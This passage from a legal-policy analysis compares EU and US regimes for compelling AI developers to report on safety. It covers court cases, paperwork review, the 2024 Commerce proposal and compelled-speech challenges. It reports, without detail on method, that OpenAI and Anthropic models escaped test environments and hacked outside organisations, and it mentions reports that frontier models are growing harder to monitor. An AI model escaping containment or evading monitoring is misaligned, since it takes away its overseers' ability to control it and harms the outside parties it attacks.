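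The Supreme Court has also upheld ongoing reporting duties. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), bankers and some of their customers challenged Bank Secrecy Act rules that required banks to keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. They relied partly on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The court found that the rules did not violate the banks' rights, because the banks were parties to the transactions and the government could reasonably ask about those transactions. It did not decide the customers' objection to the reports on domestic transactions, because no customer had shown that the rule would apply to their own transactions.

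An AI developer that reports its own safety tests is in much the same position as the banks. A developer that has to hand over its users' conversations is less able to cooperate and has stronger grounds to object, because those records contain other people's private information.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule that made hotels keep guest records and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The hotels did not contest the duty to keep records. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing.

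The city could have met this requirement easily. An officer could issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand that needs no evidence of a crime, and a hotel that objected could ask a judge to quash it. Most hotels would presumably comply. The court recognises an exception for "closely regulated" industries, but it had put only four in that group: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. A state would have difficulty persuading the court to add AI development, which until recently had almost no rules of its own.

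In 2019 a federal judge in New York applied *Patel* to a regular reporting duty. A city rule would have required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over monthly data about everyone who rented out a home through their sites. The judge blocked the rule before it took effect because it demanded private business records in bulk without any suspicion about particular hosts. A monthly demand for all of a chatbot's conversation logs would face the same objection. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments probably would not, since they are short and concern the developer's own conduct.

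US companies are therefore less likely than European ones to defeat a demand by arguing that its reasons are vague, but more likely to get a judge to review the demand before they must comply.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office says it prefers dialogue, but it sent formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models had broken out of test environments during the summer and hacked outside organisations.

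Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in Europe, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Competition law uses the same name for its non-binding requests, and the consequences look similar. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a further request to a company that does not reply, and a company that ignores the second request risks a fine.

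More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. Other questions covered the access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. She said some providers had not received the formal request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months.

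Virkkunen did not name any companies in August. On 9 October she told a special meeting of the scientific panel that the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Three days later, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that she had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received requests.

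On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the two companies' incidents. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin's (2026) summary of the Euronews report, both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office had judged the documents insufficient. Some later coverage dates the requests to October, but the topics Virkkunen listed that month match those of the August letters, so the October news was probably that the recipients' names had become public.

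The follow-up questions give the best indication of what the voluntary documents lacked. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company that volunteers an account of an accident can choose which accident to describe, so even an accurate account may not reveal whether there were others. A formal request presses the company to be complete, because it comes with a warning of fines for omissions.

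### Does the Act cover a laboratory's internal tests?

Both companies' models escaped during testing, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that the Act therefore does not cover these incidents. If they are right, a laboratory could lose control of a dangerous prototype without breaking EU AI law, though it might still break laws on hacking.

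The opposing argument, that the duties apply before release, relies on Article 55, which covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. The companies can reply that the duties apply to providers, and that a company is not yet the provider of a model it has never released.

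The exemption has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A model's accidental escape onto the internet fits that definition badly.

Much therefore depends on whether each model was already on sale when it escaped. If it was, the exemption for testing before release does not, by its wording, apply. If it was an unreleased prototype, the companies have a serious argument that the exemption applies. They might also point out that these breaches happened before the Commission could impose fines, although the duties already applied to new models.

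The exemption is a better defence against a fine than a reason to refuse to answer. The Commission cannot tell whether the exemption applies without knowing which model escaped, whether customers were already using it and how the test was set up. Under the *Qualcomm* standard, the Commission could reasonably suppose that the answers would help it decide whether the companies had broken the Act.

### Formal investigations in preparation

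On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

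Under the July regulation, the Commission can gather evidence by requesting information and demanding access to a model before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach appears likely at first sight, it can also keep the model off the market in the meantime.

The process that can end in a fine starts when the Commission opens proceedings. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can then see the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally read the whole file without redactions. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case with a formal decision. It can reopen the case if that decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so a company that avoids a fine by giving an evasive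 answer may face the same investigation again.

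## How does US paperwork review test a reporting duty?

A US federal agency that wants to ask a whole industry the same questions usually needs permission first from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Congress created this check in the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 and renewed it in 1995, partly because it thought businesses and individuals were spending too much time on federal forms.

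The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews an information collection before the agency receives any answers, whereas European judges examine a reporting duty only after lawmakers have adopted it and a company has sued.

### Two notices and a number

*The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes the procedure. Agency officials first write down why they need the information and how they will use it, and estimate the burden. They publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and take comments for 60 days. Then they send the request to OIRA and publish another notice, after which the public has 30 days to write to OIRA directly. An agency that wants to collect information through a new regulation can take the first round of comments on the regulation and the information request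 together.

OIRA has 60 days to approve the request, demand changes or refuse. If OIRA misses the deadline, the agency can claim an approval lasting up to a year. A refusal usually blocks the collection, although commissions such as the FTC can override it by majority vote. Approval lasts three years at most. To renew it, the agency must justify the collection again and evaluate the actual burden the collection has imposed.

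Each approved collection receives a control number, which must appear on the form. Under 44 U.S.C. § 3512, an agency cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a form that lacks a valid number. A company can raise this as a complete defence at any point, including in court.

*Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), OMB's regulation under the Act, does not extend the defence to duties that Congress itself imposes by statute, such as the duty to file a tax return. OIRA must also accept that a collection mandated by statute is necessary, and can question only the details that the agency chose. If Congress copied California's incident reporting into federal law, paperwork review would affect little more than the design of the form.

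On 1 December 2026, Congress passed a bill that requires the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics office, to add computing facilities to an existing form, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. If the bill becomes law, OIRA could dispute the wording of the new questions but not whether EIA needs them.

### Practical utility

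The *Paperwork Reduction Act* requires information to have "practical utility", which it defines as an agency's ability to use the information, particularly to process it "in a timely and useful fashion". OMB's regulation is stricter and requires "actual, not merely the theoretical or potential, usefulness". Reviewers consider whether the answers will be accurate and reliable, and whether the agency has shown that it will use them in a timely way. The agency must certify that the responsible office has set aside the resources to do so.

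If an agency wanted every frontier developer to send it the full logs of its safety tests each quarter but had only two officials to read them, the logs would lack practical utility. They might contain the first sign of a dangerous capability, but nobody would find it.

As written, this test is harder to meet than the suitability stage in EU law, where the General Court accepted that Amazon's advertising register "may" limit illegal content. The US regulation also contains something close to EU law's necessity and balancing stages. The agency must show that it has taken every reasonable step to make the collection the least burdensome that meets its needs and to avoid asking for information it can already get. OIRA then considers whether the practical utility justifies the burden.

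The test depends heavily on the agency's own account. When a collection is new, nobody has used the information yet, so reviewers can judge only the agency's plan for using it. Better evidence should exist at the first renewal, three years later. Congress has also barred courts from reviewing OMB's decision to approve a collection that forms part of a rule, so a company has little chance to challenge such an approval in court as too lenient.

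An agency needs a statutory requirement or another substantial need to make companies report more often than quarterly, or to demand a written reply in under 30 days. A federal agency that wanted incident reports within 72 hours, as New York does, would probably have to show such a need, but this shouldn't be hard, since a report about an escaped model is much less useful a month later.

### Fewer than ten companies

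The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies within twelve months. OMB's regulation treats any reporting requirement in a rule of general applicability as if it reached ten respondents, however few there really are. A rule that binds all developers above a compute threshold therefore needs OMB clearance even if only three companies qualify, as may happen with frontier AI.

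If an agency instead sent the same questionnaire by letter to five laboratories, OMB would presume that it reached ten respondents only if the five made up all or most of an industry. The regulation does not say how an agency can rebut the presumption, though showing that the industry has only five members seems an obvious way. An agency that wants to avoid review therefore has some reason to write to companies privately instead of proposing a rule in public. The companies then lose the comment periods and the protection of the control number.

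The Act also exempts questions to a single person or company, and investigations of particular companies once the agency has opened a case file. In August 2026, the AI Office sent letters about copyright to more than 30 companies. A US agency could send identical questions to that many companies without clearance only if it were investigating each of them individually.

State laws fall outside the Act because it defines an agency as a body of the federal executive branch. California, New York and Illinois therefore never had to estimate burden hours or show OIRA that their offices could use the information they receive. As a result, the most important reporting duties on American AI developers have not been through the review that routine federal forms must pass.

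### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The closest the United States has come to a federal reporting duty for frontier models was a rule proposed in September 2024 by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had directed the department to collect the information.

BIS relied on the authority of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about keeping industry ready to supply the military. Section 705 lets the President demand information to study whether American industry can support national defence. BIS said in its Federal Register (2024) notice that AI models were becoming part of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether it could rely on them.

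Either of two activities would have triggered the duty:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second, provided that fast network links join its machines.

A cluster at that speed threshold would need about eleven and a half days at full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations, so the two thresholds apply to roughly the same kind of project. The cluster threshold also covered companies that own the machines but train no models themselves.

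Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS a list of the qualifying activities it was carrying out or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent it questions to answer within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company that stopped qualifying would still have had to confirm every quarter, for seven quarters, that it no longer qualified.

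The questions had to cover training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights and how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. BIS could also ask about anything else relevant to safety or national security.

### Five thousand hours

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It did not estimate the hourly cost.

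The table takes one hourly rate from another federal form. EIA put the yearly burden of a manufacturing survey at 8,484 hours and $805,895, according to PRIA's *EIA Rolls Out Annual Factory Energy Use Survey*. That comes to about $95 an hour. Lawyers and security engineers at AI laboratories cost more, so the table also uses an assumed rate of $300.

| | If 15 companies report | If five companies report |
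|---|---|---|
| Hours per company per year | 333 | 1,000 |
| Hours per company per quarter | 83 | 250 |
| Yearly cost per company at $95 an hour | $31,700 | $95,000 |
| Yearly cost per company at $300 an hour | $100,000 | $300,000 |

The total is $475,000 a year at the lower rate and $1.5 million at the higher one. The state laws impose their heavier duties starting at $500 million in revenue, and even $300,000 is 0.06% of that. All federal paperwork took 10.34 billion hours in the 2022 fiscal year, about two million times the hours this proposal would take.

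The proposal would therefore have imposed little burden, if the estimate was anywhere near right. That is hard to check, because BIS planned to write the questions only after a company had sent its notification, so the 5,000 hours cannot have come from timing a draft questionnaire. The bureau also did not explain how it divided the hours among companies, and the total cannot be right at the lower end of its range, where no companies would report and the burden would be zero. OMB's regulation calls for a "specific, objectively supported estimate of burden", but this figure looks more like an upper limit that someone thought reasonable.

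BIS had a better source of evidence in the compulsory survey on the same subjects that it had sent in January 2024 to companies it believed were developing such models. It could have asked those companies how long their answers took and published the average, but the notice contains no such figure.

BIS planned to cover the AI questions under an existing umbrella clearance for surveys of defence industries, number 0694-0119, instead of asking OIRA to approve them as a new collection. It considered 5,000 extra hours too few to change that clearance's burden estimate. The AI questions would then have had a valid control number, so companies would have lost the right to ignore them before anyone outside the government had seen a question.

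OIRA can approve a family of surveys in advance, under a generic clearance, and the individual questionnaires then go to OIRA without further public comment. According to the Congressional Research Service, OIRA designed these clearances for voluntary, low-burden collections that raise no policy issues, such as customer satisfaction surveys. Compulsory questions about the security of the most valuable AI models do not fit that description.

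BIS had a reasonable motive for keeping the questions open; AI changes quickly, and a questionnaire fixed in 2024 and approved for three years would have missed dangers that appeared in 2026. But the Act already allows for this, because unstandardised follow-up questions that clarify an approved answer do not count as a collection. BIS could have published a core questionnaire with a burden estimate that companies could check, and used follow-up questions to ask about new dangers.

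An estimate made before the questions exist can show whether companies of this size could afford the duty, but not whether the information collected would have practical utility. BIS named several decisions that the answers might inform, including whether to stimulate the development of certain models, which models were secure enough for defence products, and whether the government needed to counter a dangerous capability. But without the questions, a commenter could not judge whether the answers would help with any of these decisions. In BIS's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the purpose more loosely, as helping the department "keep pace with new developments in AI technology".

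### Objections, and a change of president

The public had 30 days to comment. BIS asked specifically about the quarterly schedule, the storage of sensitive answers and the thresholds, and welcomed comments on everything else.

Some critics attacked the legal basis, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI describes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law that the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to defence production. President George H.W. Bush raised a similar concern when he renewed the law in 1992, saying that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans".

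Bullock thought the objection was reasonable as policy but weak as law. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis in 2000 and 2001. He conceded that the proposal was new in one respect, because it would have continued indefinitely, whereas most earlier uses of section 705 had surveyed an industry only once.

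The companies that would have had to report objected much less. Anthropic asked to report every six months, with more time to answer and secure handling of the replies. OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only standardised questions relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. Neither opposed compulsory reporting itself, perhaps because both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

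Anthropic's request shows how much a burden estimate depends on its assumptions. Halving the number of reports halves the hours only if each report still takes the same time to write. If most of the work is describing what happened, a report covering six months takes nearly twice as long to write as one covering three, so halving the number saves little time.

Others objected to whom the rule would cover. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* criticised the use of computing power as the trigger and warned that open-source projects would struggle to say who "owns" or "possesses" a model that many people have built informally across borders. A published draft questionnaire would have helped to solve the second problem, because commenters could have pointed to the questions that an open project cannot answer.

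Bullock predicted in October 2024 that reporting requirements would remain unless the next administration scrapped them. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the information but left section 705 in place, so a later president could revive the duty without a new statute. Because the proposal never took effect, nobody found out whether the 5,000-hour estimate was right or whether BIS could have used the answers.

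### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

Paperwork review did stop a collection in 2024, in a case that began the same week as the bureau's pilot survey of AI companies. EIA wanted to know the electricity use of cryptocurrency miners, who, like AI developers, run warehouses full of computers. On 24 January its administrator, Joseph DeCarolis, asked OMB for emergency approval, which would let EIA skip both comment periods.

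The rule on *Emergency processing* allows an exception to the normal procedure where following it is reasonably likely to lead to public harm. In EIA's letter *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* (2024), DeCarolis cited a 50% rise in the price of Bitcoin over three months, which encourages mining, and a cold snap that was straining the electricity system in the central United States. EIA planned to ask 82 companies for figures every month for six months, and expected each reply to take half an hour, or 246 hours in total.

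OMB approved the survey two days later, although the argument for urgency had two weaknesses. DeCarolis admitted that EIA could not "quantitatively assess the likelihood of public harm", which is close to what the emergency rule requires an agency to show. He also planned to publish the results in the second half of 2024, long after the cold snap would end.

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued on 22 February, the day before the first replies were due. EIA promised not to enforce the survey for a month, but the judge wanted something binding. On 23 February, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas issued its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024). For 14 days, the order barred the government from requiring the plaintiffs and their members to reply, and from collecting the data at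 all. The judge thought the facts fell "far short" of justifying emergency treatment.

EIA's estimate that the form would take half an hour also hurt its case. Government lawyers argued that this was too little work to count as an injury, but the plaintiffs replied that they had already spent more than 40 hours. The judge read the form and called the estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading".

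The plaintiffs had an interest in a high number, and the 40 hours may include the one-time work of setting up records for the first reply. Nobody tested the figure at a trial. But if BIS had underestimated the time needed for its larger collection of AI reports by the same factor, each of five companies would have spent 80,000 hours a year on them, the work of about 40 full-time employees.

EIA withdrew the survey on 26 February, exactly a month after OMB approved it. In the *Notice of Agreement* (2024) that ended the dispute, it promised to destroy the data it had received and to give the public 60 days to comment on any new version. The government paid $2,199.45 towards the plaintiffs' costs and admitted no wrongdoing.

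This was much faster than in the European cases, where Qualcomm had to answer the Commission's questions almost two years before it got a judgment. But the miners won only on procedure. The judge did not suggest that the government lacked the right to ask how much electricity they used, and EIA soon planned a second survey with public comment, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

EIA has since taken the slower route with data centres. In March 2026 it started three voluntary pilot studies covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area (EIA 2026). EIA explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that the generic clearance it used for the pilots requires answers to be voluntary, and that a compulsory survey would go through full notice and comment. This approach is hard to reconcile with the bureau's plan to put compulsory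 AI questions under an umbrella clearance, although OMB had already approved that clearance for other defence-industry surveys.

On 27 November EIA proposed the compulsory version. It would cover about 1,400 respondents a year with data centres of at least one megawatt, and comments are open until 26 January 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The pilots let EIA test its questions on real companies before it had to defend a burden estimate. The drawback was a delay of at least ten months between the first pilot and the end of the first comment period.

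### The Standard Cost Model

The EU has no equivalent of the control number, but it does price paperwork. The European Commission uses the Standard Cost Model, which the Dutch government developed in the early 2000s. The formula multiplies four quantities:

yearly cost = hourly cost × hours per report × number of companies × reports per year

For the Commerce proposal with five companies, this gives $95 × 250 × 5 × 4, or $475,000. US agencies multiply much the same things to estimate burden hours, but often don't convert the hours into money. Both methods leave out work that companies would do anyway. If a laboratory already tests its models for help with biological weapons, only the time spent writing up the tests for the authority counts.

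This exclusion can considerably reduce the estimated burden of AI reporting. It also makes the estimate depend on what companies would do without the law, which is hard to know for developers that published safety frameworks partly because they expected legislation.

The Commission estimated the cost of the AI Act in a 2021 impact assessment. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models during later negotiations, so the assessment has no cost estimate for the documentation that Article 53 requires. Under the Amazon judgment, a missing impact assessment does not by itself make a European law disproportionate.

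European officials use the model mainly to track progress toward targets for reducing burdens. In 2007 EU leaders agreed to cut administrative burdens from EU law by 25% by 2012. The present Commission wants to cut them by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones by the end of its term in 2029, and it estimates the saving at €37.5 billion a year. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, is part of that effort.

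Such a target creates pressure to remove paperwork, which most businesses would welcome. It gives officials no reason to ask whether a report is useful, because the cost model leaves out what an authority does with the information. The cost model treats an hour spent describing how an AI model escaped its test environment the same as an hour spent copying an address from one form to another. The result also depends mostly on how many companies must report. Abolishing a duty like the Commerce proposal would contribute less than one fifty-thousandth of the €37.5 billion, so an official who needs savings will look at forms that hundreds of thousands of small firms fill in, whether or not the reports from a dozen AI laboratories are useful.

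## When does a reporting duty become compelled speech?

Paperwork review does not bind state legislatures, so a company that objects to California's or New York's reporting duties must rely on other law, most often the First Amendment. The Supreme Court reads the amendment's protection of free speech to include a right to stay silent. Lawyers call speech that the government requires "compelled speech."

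Ingredient lists and annual accounts are compelled speech too, and courts allow nearly all of them. The dispute is over how strong the government's reasons must be. European judges apply a single proportionality test with varying strictness, while American judges choose among three tests, and the choice of test usually decides the case.

### The three standards

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the tests in roughly these terms:

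| Standard | Speech it covers | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Rules about the content of speech, including most orders to say something specific | The law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest | Law fails |
| *Central Hudson* (intermediate scrutiny) | Commercial speech | The interest is substantial, the law directly advances it, and the law is not more extensive than necessary | Could go either way |
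| *Zauderer* | Required statements in commercial speech that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome | Law survives |

The lower two standards take their names from Supreme Court cases about advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980), New York's utility regulator had banned electricity companies from promoting the use of electricity. The court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban served it, but struck the ban down because it also covered advertisements for efficient appliances. Commercial speech gets this protection only if it concerns lawful activity and does not mislead. Since 1989, the court has read "necessary" to require only a reasonable fit between means and ends.

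In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer promised women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The court let Ohio require him to disclose the possible costs, because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about what it sells.

Suppose a state made AI developers publish the number of serious incidents they had last year. Under *Zauderer*, the state would only have to show that publishing the figure was reasonably related to a goal such as informing customers. Under *Central Hudson*, it would also have to offer some evidence that publishing the figure helps, and show that it had not asked for much more than it needed. Under strict scrutiny, it would have to show that no milder measure, including voluntary reporting, would work, and it would probably lose.

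### How lenient review became harder to get

Until 2018, courts usually reviewed factual disclosure duties on businesses under *Zauderer*. That year, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court considered a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics, many run by opponents of abortion, to display a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The court refused, by five votes to four, to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority said it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings or purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. It did not explain how to tell when a subject becomes controversial.

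The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, applied the ruling to reporting duties in 2024. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The trial judge upheld the reporting requirement under *Zauderer*. The appeals judges decided that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and ruled against the state. The panel suggested that California could have required companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. It objected, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, that the state made companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" in categories the state had chosen.

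*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided three weeks earlier, concerned reports on the risks that online services pose to children. Those reports were less obviously political, but the judges still applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement because it made businesses "opine on and mitigate" the risk that children would see harmful content. A company that has to decide which content is harmful and reduce children's exposure to it acts partly as a censor for the state.

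Judges have also disagreed about whether a scientific dispute makes a disclosure controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* and let Berkeley require warnings about carrying a phone in a pocket, although scientists disagreed about the danger of phone radiation. Courts later rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide (a chemical that forms when food is fried or baked) and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about those risks. If the later cases are right, AI developers have a strong argument, because experts disagree about nearly every catastrophic risk a safety report might discuss.

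### A climate law, sorted item by item

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on two California climate laws that business groups had sued to block. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on climate-related financial risks every two years. The judges estimated that the first law covers about 1,971 companies and the second about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

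| Item | What it covers | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 emissions | The company's own sources | Intermediate | Allowed |
| Scope 2 emissions | Electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys | Intermediate | Allowed |
| Scope 3 emissions | Suppliers, customers and others it does not control | Strict | Blocked for now |
| Climate-risk report (SB 261) | How climate change may affect the business | Strict | Blocked for now |

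The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the judges' comparison of the figures to "product warnings in capital markets". No company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. As evidence that the duty works, the judges had studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where governments made companies report them. The majority rejected the argument that California should have estimated the emissions itself.

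Even on these items, the panel rejected California's argument that the reports would correct misleading green advertising. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges found too little evidence that companies routinely misled anyone. That finding could matter in later cases, because some judges want to confine *Zauderer* to laws against deception. The panel did not have to decide whether *Zauderer* applied, since the duty passed the harder test.

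The Scope 3 reporting requirement failed because other companies hold the data. A reporting company would have to collect the figures from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and the judges thought neither method was accurate enough to justify requiring the reports. They preferred voluntary reporting or estimates by the state. California also had no evidence that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions.

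The climate-risk reporting requirement failed because it called for opinions. Companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and explain how climate change should influence their strategy. In the majority's words, this meant answering "a speculative and contested policy question". According to Morrison Foerster, the judges suggested encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly as less restrictive alternatives.

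The second suggestion reverses the reasoning in *Fedesa*, where European hormone makers argued that informing consumers was a milder alternative to a ban. A cap on emissions would cost most companies far more than a report, but it counts as the milder measure under the First Amendment because it does not regulate their speech. By the same reasoning, a court could tell California to regulate how AI laboratories test their models instead of asking what they think of the results.

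The ruling settles only what California may enforce while the case continues, and one of the three judges, Mark Bennett, dissented in part. The trial court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without Scope 3. If it cannot, the Scope 1 and 2 duties could be struck down too, although the judges found them likely to be constitutional. Lawmakers who add a constitutionally doubtful requirement to a reporting law put the sound ones at risk, unless they make clear that each remains valid if others are struck down.

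### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

An AI company has already challenged a disclosure law of its own. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, makes developers of generative AI publish a high-level summary of their training data. It covers small developers as well as frontier ones. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the summary must include:

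- the general sources and characteristics of the data;
- how the datasets relate to the system's intended purpose;
- the approximate size of the data, as a range or estimate;
- whether the data contains copyrighted or licensed material;
- whether it contains personal information;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* notes that the duty under AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, including those no longer in regular use. Models used solely for cybersecurity, flying aircraft or national defence are exempt. AB 2013 sets no penalty itself, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) points out that an illustrator could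 learn from a summary of the training data which dataset to check, but not whether it includes a particular drawing.

OpenAI and Anthropic published short, general summaries. Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and asked for an injunction suspending enforcement against it during the case.

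On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block AB 2013. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, strict scrutiny applies to a public disclosure duty unless it concerns commercial speech. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech, because the training-data summaries it requires help people compare AI models and so relate to an "actual or potential" transaction. xAI had cited a legislative analysis to argue that the law's real aim was to root out political bias in training data. Bernal noted that the passage on bias came from a supporter's testimony and that the law requires no disclosure about bias.

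He then had to choose between the two lower standards. He leaned towards finding the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and AB 2013 seemed to him "even further afield" from that setting. So he applied *Central Hudson*. To get an injunction, a company must usually show that it will probably win, and Bernal thought it too early to tell whether "high level summaries" went further than necessary. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" once the facts were in. As Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses, he refused emergency relief without declaring the law constitutional.

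xAI appealed. In its brief of May 2026, it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. It wants strict scrutiny, partly because it says the law discriminates against its views. It also says the exemptions make the law depend on the content of speech, which Sokhansanj considers weak, since the exemptions turn on what a system is for and not on what anybody says. Its most far-reaching argument is that *Zauderer* applies only to deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale.

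California replied in July that the law requires disclosure of facts that help people choose between AI models. "That is classic commercial speech," wrote Attorney General Rob Bonta in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Supporters of the law went further and asked the judges to apply lenient review. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for broader speech rights, told the court that lenient review suits laws that help accurate commercial information circulate (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

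Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. Its counsel, Ben Rashkovich, told Transformer for *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that repeated requests for injunctions would still do harm, because laws would pause and resume unpredictably while models improve.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The climate ruling came nine days before the hearing, and a published opinion normally binds later panels of the same court. The ruling helps California, because a developer's choice of training data is a fact about its own operations. xAI could reply that much of the data came from other people, as Scope 3 emissions do. But the developer chose the data and can check its own records, while a company reporting Scope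 3 emissions has to ask others or guess. The panel could also follow both Bernal and the climate ruling by applying *Central Hudson* without deciding the scope of *Zauderer*.

### Trade secrets and vague terms

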